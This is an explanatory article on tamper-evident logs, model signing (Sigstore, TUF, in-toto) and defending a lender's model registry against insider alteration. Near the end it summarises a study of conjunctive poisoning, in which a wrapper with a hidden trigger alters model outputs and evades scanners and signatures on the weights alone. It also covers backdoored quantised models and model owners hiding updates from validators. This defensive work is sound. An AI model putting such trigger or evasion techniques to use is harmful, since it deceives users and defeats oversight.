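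The design divides the work among clients, which produce events, a logger, which stores them, and auditors, who make the logger prove that it still holds the events unaltered. At the lender, the clients could be the registry server and the approval program, and the logger could be a separate log server. An outside firm could run the auditor's software. The design doesn't trust the logger, but it does trust a client when the client submits an event, so it also protects any false entries that clients submit.

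### One form for every change

Before software can hash a registry change, it has to turn the change into bytes by fixed rules. If the rules let it write the same change in two ways, say with the fields in a different order, the hashes will differ and the auditor will get a false alarm. If two different changes can produce the same bytes, an attacker can swap them without changing the hash. For example, if the software joins a model's name to its version number, version 2 of "credit1" and version 12 of "credit" both become "credit12".

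In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) requires any two different events to differ in at least one encoded field. The software hashes each field separately and signs the list of hashes, so every record has the same length. Kao proves that nobody could make one record fit two different events without breaking the hash function. The fixed length also hides how much text an event contained, which matters in medicine, where a long record may reveal that a patient had a scan.

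Investigators can't read hashes, so the lender should store the plain text of each record as well. The text should include the old value, which MLflow's alias table and webhook messages both omit. The four changes would produce these records:

| Change | What changed | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alias "champion" | 12 | 13 |
| B | Approval tag of version 13 | rejected | approved |
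| C | Address of version 12 | store/credit/12 | store/credit/13 |
| C | Recorded hash of version 12 | a41f… | e9b2… |
| D | Alias "champion" | 12 | 9 |

Each record also needs a number, a time, the account that made the change, and a reference to the approval or emergency that explains it.

### The hash chain

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it. Let r_i be record number i, H the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two strings of bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as all zeros, and continues by the rule

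h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Each hash depends on its own record and every earlier one, so h_5000 depends on all 5,000 records. If a database administrator edits record 3,000, anyone who recomputes the chain gets a value for h_3000 that differs from the stored one, which shows where the edit is. Deleting a record or swapping two has the same effect.

The administrator can recompute the chain too, because H involves no secret. They can edit record 3,000, then calculate and store new values for h_3000 to h_5000, which takes a laptop a few milliseconds. Every link then matches, so a chain that one person can rewrite in full reveals an edit only if that person fails to update the hashes.

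The defence is to keep a copy of the full 32-byte latest hash where the administrator can't change it. If the administrator rewrites the chain, its final hash will differ from the copy. To make them match, the administrator would need two different histories with the same final hash, and Kao shows that two such histories of equal length must contain a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The proof doesn't fully cover histories of different lengths, because someone might in theory find an input that hashes to the all-zero starting value. Storing the number of records beside the hash removes this problem.

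A checkpoint consists of that number, the latest hash and the time, signed with the log server's private key. The signature stops the administrator from sending out false checkpoints in the server's name. Each checkpoint protects every record before it, but not later ones.

Checking a long chain is slow because, to prove that one old event is in it, the logger has to supply everything that came after. Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average for a log of 80 million events. This would not be a problem for the lender, because the hashes for 5,000 registry changes come to 160 kilobytes and an auditor can recompute them all in well under a second. A hash chain with outside checkpoints is enough for a log that contains only one company's registry changes.

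### Keys that the server destroys

If the last checkpoint was sent out at midnight and an intruder takes over the log server at 2 a.m., they can rewrite two hours of records. Forward-secure logging protects the records from those two hours. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the idea in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a logging system based on it soon afterwards.

The log server and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, K_1. For each record the server computes a message authentication code, a short value that depends on the record and the key and that nobody can compute without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

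t_i = MAC(K_i, r_i), then K_(i+1) = H(K_i)

An intruder who arrives after record 3,000 finds K_3001. They can derive every later key and forge every later record, but they can't reverse the hash to recover K_3000, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered version of record 3,000 or any earlier record. The trusted machine kept K_1, so it can derive all the keys and check the whole log.

The intruder can still delete records from the end of the log. If they delete records 2,991 to 3,000, the remaining records all have valid codes. They can't add valid new records after that point, because K_2991 no longer exists, so the log has to stop there. If the server also logs the regular signal used to detect a stopped log forwarder, the missing signals would reveal the deletion.

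The scheme also depends on the server erasing its old keys. A snapshot of a virtual machine may preserve K_1, and a cloud administrator who can open the snapshot can then forge the log from the beginning. Whoever runs the trusted machine can do the same. Later designs use signature keys that change over time to prevent forgery by that operator. These keys let anyone check the log without being able to forge it.

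Forward-secure logging works well against the lender's database administrator, who never has the key if the server keeps it out of the database. It does nothing against a person who has run the log server since it was installed, because no entries were written before that person had access. Crosby and Wallach think it more realistic to assume that the logger may be dishonest from the start.

### Merkle trees

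With a Merkle tree, an auditor can check one record without reading the others. For a log of eight records, the logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any record changes the root. In Crosby and Wallach's version, the logger puts a 0 before each record and a 1 before each pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

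To prove that record 3 is in the log, the logger sends it with an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the one for record 4, the one for records 1 and 2 together, and the one for records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root in the latest checkpoint. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. All the hashes in a chain of the same length would take up about 34 megabytes.

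A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown between two checkpoints. Suppose the log had three records on Monday and has seven on Friday, and the auditor has both roots but none of the records. The logger sends five hashes: one for records 1 and 2 together, one each for records 3 and 4, one for records 5 and 6 together, and one for record 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's root from the first two hashes, with blanks where later records would go, and Friday's root from all five. If both match, the first three records have not changed. If somebody had altered record 2 on Wednesday, no single hash for records 1 and 2 would produce both roots. For a log of a million records, the proof contains at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

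Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million system-log events. It needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. On one processor core of the time, it added 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. Both speeds are far more than the lender needs, since it changes its aliases a few times a month.

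Their tree also supports searches. An auditor may want to see every change to the "champion" alias this year, with an assurance that the logger left none out. The submitting software flags each record that concerns that alias. The logger then flags every hash that has a flagged record beneath it, and includes the flags when it computes the hashes above. To answer the search, the logger returns the flagged records and a single unflagged hash for each part of the tree it skips. The lender has to decide which searches to support when it creates the log, because it can't later change what the flags mean.

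These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. If a logger knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can alter the records that checkpoint covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore want every checkpoint to have some chance of being audited. They also want each client to pass on the checkpoint it receives after adding a record, so that the client can't later collude with the logger to remove that record.

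### Two logs for two readers

An intruder who controls the log server can keep two logs. The log shown to reviewers keeps "champion" on version 12, while the log shown to the deployment system has an extra record that moves it to version 13. Each log only adds records and has valid signatures and proofs, so a reader who sees only one can't tell that the other exists. Cryptographers call this a split view, and readers can detect it by comparing checkpoints.

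Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, is the best-known attempt to do this on a large scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company that browsers trust, but a careless or hacked company can issue a certificate for somebody else's site. Browsers such as Chrome now expect public logs to have accepted a site's certificate, so that site owners can discover certificates they never asked for. Each log is a Merkle tree whose root the operator signs. When the operator receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The designers wanted browsers and other parties to exchange the signed roots they had seen, a practice called gossip, but this never became common, partly because a browser that reports which certificates it has checked also reveals which sites its user visits.

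A registry log has few readers, none of them from the public, so the lender can use witnesses instead. A witness stores the last checkpoint it received. The log server sends it each new checkpoint with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the checkpoint if the proof is valid. Readers accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. The witness sees a number and a hash, so it learns nothing about the lender's models. Crosby and Wallach suggest that accounting firms could audit their clients' log servers, and the lender's accountants could also act as witnesses.

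If readers require signatures from two of three witnesses, two conflicting logs need four signatures between them. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do, so the attacker needs the log server's key and one corrupt witness. In general, with n witnesses and a requirement of k signatures, the attacker has to corrupt at least 2k − n witnesses. Requiring all three signatures means the attacker has to corrupt all three witnesses, but the log then becomes unusable whenever one witness is offline.

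Witnesses also detect a restored backup. If a thief uses a cloud credential to restore last year's database and log, the log will have fewer records than it had at the last checkpoint the witnesses signed. But witnesses don't read the records, so if a release engineer makes change A through the registry server, the witnesses will sign the checkpoint that includes it.

### What "champion" points to now

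An inclusion proof can show that a change log contains record 4,100, which set the alias "champion" to version 12. That proof remains valid after record 4,900 moves the alias to version 14. An intruder who wants the old model deployed again can therefore answer the deployment system's query with the older record and its proof. To be sure that version 12 is still current, the deployment system must also verify that no later record changed the alias.

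One way to check that a record is still current is to read all the later ones. Another is to keep a second Merkle tree of the current values, sorted by name, with entries such as "credit, alias champion, 12". After each change, the log server updates this tree and records its root in the log. In a separate paper, Crosby and Wallach call such structures authenticated dictionaries and describe lookups in which an untrusted server must prove that an item is present or absent. If the tree is sorted, the server can prove absence by showing the two neighbouring entries between which the item would appear.

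Someone must also check that the second tree matches the recorded changes. A dishonest log server could write a root in which "champion" is 13 without any record of the change, and only an auditor who replays the changes would notice. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2019) notes that existing public logs offer short proofs of lookups or short proofs that the log has only been added to, but never both. The other proof needs data in proportion to the size of the log, so only a few large auditors can check it and everyone else has to trust them. The paper's design makes both proofs short.

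The lender doesn't need it, because its deployment system can keep a copy of all 5,000 records, fetch the new ones each night and work out the current values itself. The system should also reject any checkpoint with fewer records than the last one it received, since an old answer will match an old checkpoint.

### A ledger inside the database

A separate log server takes extra work to run and misses changes made by direct SQL. Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 and Azure SQL, the version that Microsoft hosts, include a feature called ledger that does the logging inside the database. *SQL Ledger* (Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) presented the design, and the hosted version became generally available in May 2022 (Vanhove, 2022, *Ledger now generally available in Azure SQL Database*). MLflow can use SQL Server as its database, so the lender could in principle put its registry there.

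According to Microsoft's *Ledger overview*, when a transaction changes rows in a ledger table, the database hashes the rows with SHA-256 and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose root represents the transaction. It combines the transactions in another tree, whose root forms a block. It hashes each block's root with the previous block's root, which links the blocks in a hash chain. The hash of the newest block, the "database digest", serves as a checkpoint for every ledger table.

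In the usual kind of ledger table, the database also moves the old version of each changed row into a history table. After change A, the alias row contains 13 and the history contains 12, and a built-in view shows both in order. Nobody can edit the history through SQL. Someone who controls the machine can still edit the database's files on disk, but the files will then no longer match the hashes.

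To find such edits, someone runs a verification procedure that recomputes the hashes from the current tables and compares the result with digests saved earlier. The digests must be stored outside the database, because an attacker who could also change them could rewrite everything undetected, as with the simple hash chain. Microsoft suggests write-once storage or a separate service called Azure Confidential Ledger.

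Verification detects tampering with the ledger, not unapproved changes. Suppose the lender's database administrator moves "champion" to version 13 with an ordinary SQL statement. The database records this in the ledger as a valid transaction, and that night's verification succeeds. The administrator can't erase the entry, though, as they could erase a row in a history table the lender had built itself. According to MSSQLTips' *Introduction to Azure SQL Database Ledger for Data Tampering Protection*, written when the feature was in preview, nobody can switch the ledger off for a table either. But somebody still has to compare the entry with the approvals to find out whether the change was approved.

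Many customers don't run the verification, according to *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* (Vanhove, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog. The post includes a script that automates it, but the script gets the locations of the saved digests from the database being checked. An attacker who controls the database might be able to supply false locations. An auditor would do better to bring their own copies of the digests, restore a backup on a machine the lender's administrators can't reach, and verify it there.

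Microsoft's overview says the feature keeps the performance of an ordinary SQL database but gives no measurements. The database does extra hashing for every changed row and keeps every old row, which could burden a busy payments system but would hardly matter for a registry. Moving to the ledger is probably the bigger burden. MSSQLTips reports that existing tables can't be converted, so the lender would have to copy its records into new ones. The ledger would reveal only edits made after the copy, so a tag that somebody had falsified in May would enter it as "approved". MLflow's upgrades also alter the registry's tables, so the lender would need to test each upgrade against the ledger's restrictions.

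Amazon had a comparable product, the Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which kept current and past versions of each document and a Merkle tree of their hashes. In 2024 Amazon announced that it would close the service, and support ended on 31 July 2025. Customers who still wanted to prove that old records were unchanged had to keep an export of them, the old digests, and software that could recompute the hashes without Amazon. A lender may have to explain a lending decision years later, so it should store its records and checkpoints in a documented format from the start, whichever product it buys.

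### Checkpoints on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a log that many independent computers store and extend by agreement, so no single operator can rewrite it. Storing the whole registry log there would be slow and costly and would make the lender's affairs public. A checkpoint is small and reveals little, so the lender could publish just the checkpoints there.

The argument in favour is that the lender doesn't have to find or pay witnesses and the checkpoints don't depend on one supplier. Directions on Microsoft (2021), an analyst firm, judged Microsoft's ledger easier to deploy than a blockchain but more vulnerable to corruption, because it relies on a central hub. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers who mostly work on blockchains, notes that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other blockchains have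 had several.

Unlike a witness, a blockchain stores whatever hash the lender sends without checking that the new log extends the old one. A dishonest log server could publish checkpoints for two different logs from two accounts. Readers are safe only if they know which account is the official one, read the blockchain directly instead of through the lender's server, and check consistency between checkpoints. Publishing also requires a private key, which a thief can steal, and usually a fee. If the lender publishes a checkpoint after every change, competitors can see when it changes its models, so it should publish on a fixed schedule.

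Blockchain programs get outside facts through a service called an oracle. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee where data came from but not that it is correct. The same limit applies to a checkpoint of the lender's log. They also report that mainstream AI developers have barely adopted decentralised governance or infrastructure. For one lender, three witnesses and a copy in write-once storage give as much protection as a blockchain and are easier to manage. A blockchain makes more sense for several organisations that share a registry and can't agree on whom to trust.

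### Ledgers for models and training records

Some researchers want to protect records of how a model was made, as well as records of which model is in service. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) lists MLflow among systems that record a model's history without letting anyone verify it. The paper's system, FG-Trac, logs what happens to each training example, including whether it went into the training or the test set, and estimates how much it influenced particular predictions. It puts the log entries in a Merkle tree and periodically publishes the root on a blockchain. The published part stays the same size however many examples there are, but the private log grows with every event.

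With such a log, if a data scientist inserted a false dataset record into a colleague's old run, as the missing permission check in MLflow allowed, the hashes would no longer match. The influence estimates take the most computation, because the work grows with the number of training examples, the size of the model and the number of saved stages of training. A lender could leave them out and keep the rest. FG-Trac disguises people's identities by hashing each user's identifier, but anyone who can list the possible identifiers, such as every eight-digit customer number, can hash them all and find the match. The lender should therefore use a stronger method.

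Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, deals with models that go on learning while in service, for which a version number means little. The proposal is a hash chain over the model's successive states. If W_t is the full set of weights after update t and B_t is the data that produced the update, then

h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_(t−1) ‖ Hash(B_t))

A validator who holds the latest hash could then detect any change to the model's recorded history. The formula as written makes this hard, because recomputing a link requires the complete weights from that moment, and Nagaraj considers storing them all infeasible. Putting a hash of the weights into the chain instead of the weights themselves would let a validator check the links with 32 bytes per state. The validator would need the weights only to check a particular state.

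In the second half of the paper, Nagaraj assumes the model's owner is the adversary. A bank that must stop and revalidate a model whenever it reports a large update has a reason to update without reporting. Nagaraj proves that any monitoring based only on reported measurements will miss some sufficiently small changes to the weights, and concludes that validators also have to inspect the model directly from time to time. The proof doesn't specify how small the changes are, so validators can't use it to decide how often to inspect.

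### Changes A to D, with a tamper-evident log

Suppose the lender's registry server submits every change to a separate log server, which sends a checkpoint to three witnesses each minute. Once an hour, an auditor's program replays the log, compares the result with the registry's rows through a read-only login, and checks that every change has an approval.

| How somebody makes the change | What the log contains | What exposes it |
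|---|---|---|
| A, B or D by a release engineer through the server | A true entry with the old and new values | The entry has no approval |
| A, B, C or D by direct SQL | Nothing | The rows differ from the replayed log |
| A, B, C or D by direct SQL in a ledger database | An entry under the account that sent the statement | The entry has no approval |
| A, B, C or D by an intruder on the registry server who suppresses the entry | Nothing | The rows differ from the replayed log |
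| False answers from the registry server | Nothing, and the rows are correct | Only a check by the deployment system |
| Any of these, followed by an edit to the log | The edited entry | The log no longer matches the witnesses' checkpoints |

Change C can now be detected, because the log still records the address `store/credit/12` and the hash a41f… for version 12, and the attacker can't alter those entries after a checkpoint has been sent out. Change D remains the hardest to judge, because its entry looks like an emergency repair. But the engineer has to give a reason when making the change and can't reword it after the lender discovers which applicants benefited.

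An ordinary user can still get an alias moved by recording a false accuracy that the promotion script acts on. If the lender's log covers new metric values as well as registry changes, it will contain the false accuracy and the data scientist's name a few records before the alias move.

How long a change can stand depends on three delays. First, an attacker who controls the log server can rewrite an entry until the next checkpoint leaves the machine, which here takes up to a minute. In Microsoft's ledger this delay was about 30 seconds for a new block, according to MSSQLTips, plus the time until somebody saved the digest. Second, the change goes unnoticed until the next audit, which can be up to an hour away. Third, a person has to respond. If somebody moves "champion" at 1:55 a.m., the scoring job runs at 2:00 and the audit at 2:30, so the alarm goes off after the lender has scored the applications.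 If nobody is on duty until 9:00, the wrong scores stand for seven hours.

Running an audit immediately before and after the scoring job would cut the second delay to minutes. The lender could also hold the night's decisions until the later audit passes. Applicants wouldn't notice, because their letters go out in the morning.

If a database administrator moved the alias and then moved it back between audits, the row comparison would miss the change, but a ledger database would record both moves.

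### When a check fails

A failed check proves that two things disagree, and the auditor's first task is to preserve both by copying the log, the registry's rows, the checkpoints and the failed proof to storage that the lender's administrators can't reach, before anyone attempts a repair. Chen and colleagues' FG-Trac refuses to release records that fail verification and warns the user. This protects the public from false information, but an investigator needs to see the altered records.

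The next step is to rule out innocent causes, such as a backup restored after a disk failure or an upgrade that changed how the software encodes records. A restored backup usually produces a log that matches an old checkpoint exactly and then stops. Two validly signed checkpoints with the same number of records but different hashes are more serious, because a working log server never signs both. Either somebody has misused the server's key or its software is badly broken.

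The auditor can then use the saved checkpoints to locate the alteration. They recompute the hash from the current log at the size a checkpoint gives, and look for the last checkpoint that matches. Every record up to that point is intact, and the first altered record comes between that checkpoint and the next. With a checkpoint each minute, this narrows the search to one minute's records. A binary search over a year's worth of these checkpoints takes about 19 attempts.

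To restore the altered record, the lender needs a full copy of the log from before the change, because nobody can recover a record from its hash. The auditor can then hash the original record from that copy and confirm that it fits the old checkpoint, which proves to anyone with that checkpoint that the copy is genuine.

The lender still has to score applications during the investigation. It can work out from the last good checkpoint which version was champion, and have the deployment system load that version by its hash until the investigation ends. It should replace the log server's signing key and begin a new log whose first record contains the last good checkpoint of the old one. The person who makes these decisions shouldn't be one of the administrators who could have made the change. At a lender with two database and two cloud administrators, that probably means someone outside the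 technical staff.

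## How can a deployment system reject an altered record?

A tamper-evident log can reveal that somebody moved "champion", but perhaps only after the nightly job has scored the applications with the wrong model. The deployment system could prevent this by refusing to load that model. Its current hash check doesn't stop change C, which also rewrites the recorded hash, so the expected hash needs a signature that nobody can produce by editing the registry.

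Suppose the lender's model-risk team signs a manifest for each version, which is a list of the model's files with the hash of each one. The nightly job then takes four steps before it runs the model:

1. It reads its own policy, a small file on the scoring machine that names the signer it accepts for the credit model.
2. It fetches the manifest and the signature, and checks that this signer signed this manifest.
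3. It downloads the model's files, hashes each one and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It loads the model only if every hash matches and no file is missing or extra.

The manifest and signature can be stored beside the model in the artefact store. An attacker who reaches them can delete them, which stops the deployment job, but can't forge replacements. The policy file, which lists the accepted signer, must be stored where nobody can change it through the registry. Otherwise, an attacker could upload a substitute model, sign it with their own key and list themselves as the accepted signer.

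*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026), a proposal for software packages, also has the receiving side decide whom to trust. The registry adds its signature to the publisher's, and each customer keeps a fingerprint of the registry's key, so customers can detect an impostor registry. But McCann assumes that the attacker can't break into the real one. An intruder on the lender's registry server could sign with the registry's own key, so the lender needs signatures from people or programs outside that server.

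### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a common format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). One signature covers a set of files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units that a language model processes. The signature is a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it.

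The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists each file and its hash. The middle layer is an envelope that joins the statement to its signature, which avoids having to publish two files, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The outer layer adds the certificate or public key that a verifier needs. Signers can use an ordinary key, a certificate from their company, or the Sigstore service. The reference software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also supports hardware devices that hold the private key, according to its documentation.

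To verify a model signed through Sigstore, the user has to enter the signer identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. This is necessary because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key, so a check that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's.

### Sigstore's certificates and public log

Signers must protect a long-lived private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that the signer uses once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method for every machine-learning pipeline.

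The training job proves its identity to a login service and receives a token. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the job's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, discards the private key, and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor works like the Merkle-tree logs in the previous section and returns a proof that the log contains the entry. The job uploads the certificate and the proof along with the model.

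The certificate has expired by the time a deployment system checks the model, perhaps months later, but Rekor's entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid. The deployment system checks the proof, compares the identity in the certificate with its policy, and then checks the signature and the files.

An insider who can run a job under the company's identity will get a valid certificate, and Rekor, Sigstore's log, will record the signing like any other. The company will find out only if somebody watches the log for entries under its identity and compares them with the releases it knows about. Sigstore therefore goes too far in presenting the log as a way to keep a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name.

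Publishers have been quicker to sign models than deployment systems have been to check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, dates version 1.0 of the model-signing specification to April 2025, and OpenSSF formally introduced the format on 25 June 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write it, says NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Kliukovkin confirms that NVIDIA signs its models in NGC, but reports that as of July 2026 organisations still had to set up signature checks on downloaded models by hand.

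### Changes A to D against signed files

The table shows what happens when the attacker can rewrite anything in the registry and the artefact store but holds no signing key. In the middle column, the deployment system also ignores the approval tag and looks for a signed approval. In the last column, it ignores the alias as well and reads the current champion from a signed release list with a serial number and an expiry date.

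| Attack | Signature on each version's files | Signed approval as well | Signed release list as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | Loads version 13, whose files have a genuine signature | Stops, because nobody signed an approval of 13 | Loads version 12 |
| B alone | Misleads whoever reads the tag | No effect on the system | No effect on the system |
| C with a new, unsigned file | Stops | Stops | Stops |
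| C with version 13's files | Stops only if the signed statement names the version | Stops | Stops |
| D | Loads version 9 | Loads version 9, whose approval is genuine | Loads version 12 |

Signing the files alone therefore defeats change C only if the signature covers the version's name. Otherwise, an attacker could point version 12 at version 13's files and copy the signature across. If the training pipeline signs every model it produces, that signature is valid and comes from the right signer, even though the reviewers rejected version 13. Kliukovkin describes the same weakness, in which an attacker who controls storage substitutes an older signed version or a different model by the same signer. He recommends that the policy state the expected model name and, where possible, the version.

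### What else needs a signature

A signed approval should contain every fact the deployment system relies on. For version 12 it might read: credit model, version 12, manifest hash a41f…, test report 7be0…, approved for unsecured personal loans, in production, until 31 December. If the approval named only the model and the version, an attacker could attach it to other files. The hash of the test report identifies the exact report the reviewers saw, so nobody can replace a poor report with a better one afterwards.

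The intended use matters because a lender has several models. Suppose the reviewers also signed an approval for a store-card model, which is meant for small credit limits and tolerates more defaults. If that approval didn't mention store cards, an attacker could make the personal-loan system load the store-card model, and every signature would be genuine. Similarly, including the words "in production" lets the system reject versions that the lender approved only for a trial.

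The expiry date helps against change D. If approvals last 90 days, version 9's approval from last year has expired, so the system won't load version 9 even if the alias points to it. Somebody has to renew the approval of any model that stays in service longer than that, though a lender that retrains every month or two would rarely need to.

An expiry date alone doesn't let reviewers withdraw an approval early, though. If they discover a serious flaw in version 12 a week after approving it, their signature stays valid for another 83 days, and an attacker can keep presenting it. The deployment system also needs to check whether an approval is still current.

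### How The Update Framework stops old statements

Software updaters have the same problem. In a rollback attack, an attacker who can't forge an update offers an old, genuine one with a known security hole. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the current version as the newest, so the user never receives the fix. The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Samuel and three colleagues described in 2010, protects against both. McCann summarises its approach as separating roles, requiring several keys to sign (threshold signing) and replacing keys over time.

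TUF divides the signing among four roles. The lifetimes in the table are examples for the lender.

| Role | What it signs | Who might hold the key | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for each role, and how many must sign | Senior staff, offline | One year |
| Targets | The release list: usable versions, their hashes, and the current champion | Model-risk reviewers | 90 days |
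| Snapshot | The serial number of the current release list | A signing program | One week |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | A signing program | One day |

Each night the deployment system starts from the root statement, which the lender installed with it. It fetches the timestamp, checks the signature and expiry date, and reads which snapshot is current. The snapshot gives the serial number of the release list. The system fetches that list, checks it, reads the champion's hash, and compares it with the hash of the files it downloads. At each step it also rejects any statement with a lower serial number than one it has already accepted.

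Suppose the current release list is number 57 and names version 12 as champion, while last year's list, number 41, named version 9. An intruder on the registry server sends the deployment system number 41 with its genuine signatures. The deployment system rejects the old list because it has already accepted number 57. A newly installed scoring machine has no record of number 57, but it also rejects the old list because last year's timestamp has expired.

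Suppose the reviewers withdraw version 12 by issuing list 58, but the intruder keeps supplying list 57. List 57 has valid signatures, and its serial number is no lower than the last one. But the timestamp expires within a day and the intruder can't make a new one, so the withdrawn model stays in service for a day at most. An approval with a 90-day expiry could have kept it in service for months.

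The lender can still roll back in an emergency. The reviewers issue list 58 with version 11 as champion, and the system accepts it because the list is newer, even though the model is older. The roles need different keys because some keys are easier to steal. The timestamp key, for example, must be on a connected machine because a program has to sign with it every day. A thief could use that key to prolong a freeze until the snapshot expired, but couldn't add a rejected model to the release list.

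The OpenSSF format doesn't include a way to refuse an old but genuine signature. Kliukovkin lists this problem, called freshness, among the open questions in his own design. A lender that adopts model signing has to add serial numbers and expiry dates itself, for example by running TUF alongside it.

### How in-toto ties test results to a hash

The reviewers sign their decision, but an attacker may have falsified the test results they based it on. The lender can prevent this by having the test program sign its results.

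The in-toto framework gives such statements a common form. Each has a subject, identified by a name and a hash, and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about that subject. For version 12, the subject would be the hash of the manifest, and the predicate would hold the accuracy, the default rates for each group of applicants, the hash of the test data and the date. The signature covers the whole statement, so it fails if somebody copies the predicate into a statement about version 13. The policy accepts results only from the test program's key, so it also rejects a false accuracy figure from a data scientist.

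In-toto can also check a sequence of steps. As McCann describes it, a signed layout specifies which steps a product must go through and who may perform each one. Each step produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs. The lender's layout could require training, testing and review, and require the output hash of training to match the input hash of testing. If somebody swapped the file between those two steps, the hashes would differ.

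Test reports arrive after training, so the lender has to decide whether the model's signature should cover them. ralphbean, a contributor to the discussion about the OpenSSF format, raises the same question about other signed statements, such as records of how a model was built. If the signature covered the reports, somebody would have to sign the model again for every new report. The lender can avoid this by keeping the reports separate and having the deployment system's policy require them. The policy has to require a favourable statement, because if it only checked for unfavourable ones, an attacker could delete version 13's rejection and the system would treat that version as approved.

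A signed report can still be false. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies in September 2024. One participant said that in-toto statements were not yet reaching customers, and the group thought producers could fabricate claims about their own build process. The sample is small and the discussion is two years old, but the risk of fabrication doesn't depend on the date. The lender can address it by having a team other than the model's developers run the test program.

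### Attacks through files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Many organisations sign the weights but not the smaller text files that determine how a program uses them. For a language model, these files include the prompt template, which surrounds the user's question with fixed text, and the script that edits the answer before the user sees it.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that left each model unchanged and altered only its wrapper (the script that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and a configuration file. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the configuration file contained hashes of the marker and of the wrapper. When both hashes matched, the wrapper changed the finished answer, for instance by inserting a banner. Neither file looked suspicious on its own.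 The team chose harmless changes, but a wrapper could also reorder recommendations or alter a disclaimer.

With no defence, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main experiment. When a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and configuration, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. This drop is not evidence that partial signing helps, because the hidden condition fired every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute the lower figures to how outputs were formatted, parsed and filtered. With scanners that examined the configuration or the wrapper separately, the figure was 71% to 80%. Ordinary testing would also have missed the attack, because scores changed by less than two percentage points on six of the seven benchmarks.

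If the signature also covers the wrapper and the configuration, the attack fails because any edit breaks the signature. Arif and colleagues derive this from how signing works, so they did not need to measure it. Their attack requires a secret key on the machine that runs the model, which an outsider would find hard to place there. An attacker willing to accept a greater risk of discovery could edit the template instead.

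The lender's model has no prompt, but files other than the weights also affect its decisions. One script fills in missing income values before scoring, and a configuration file holds the cut-off score below which the lender rejects an application. An attacker who raised or lowered the cut-off would change thousands of decisions without changing the weights. The signed manifest should therefore list the scripts and the configuration file, and the deployment system should reject any file that the manifest doesn't list.

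### When the signed file is not the file that runs

Large language models often run in a quantised form, which stores each weight in fewer bits (four instead of sixteen, say) so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The developer signs the original weights, and somebody else, often a volunteer, publishes the quantised file. The developer's signature doesn't match that file because quantisation changes the weights.

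The volunteer can sign the quantised file, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the signature shows only who published it. A dishonest publisher can quantise a model with a backdoor and sign the result, and the signature will still be valid. To confirm that the file came from the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes.

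Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models, in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion with confidence. The original weights and the calibration data were available for as many as 148, so the usual obstacle was that the publisher had not described how they built the conversion software.

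Researchers tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. None of the four-bit files came out identical when they used only the publisher's information. They then added a list of the number format used for each part of the model and one compiler setting, which affects how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds. With these, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on an Intel-type processor, and five of eight on an ARM processor. In a separate test, turning off the rounding shortcut made the two kinds of processor produce matching files of the types tested, and the loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

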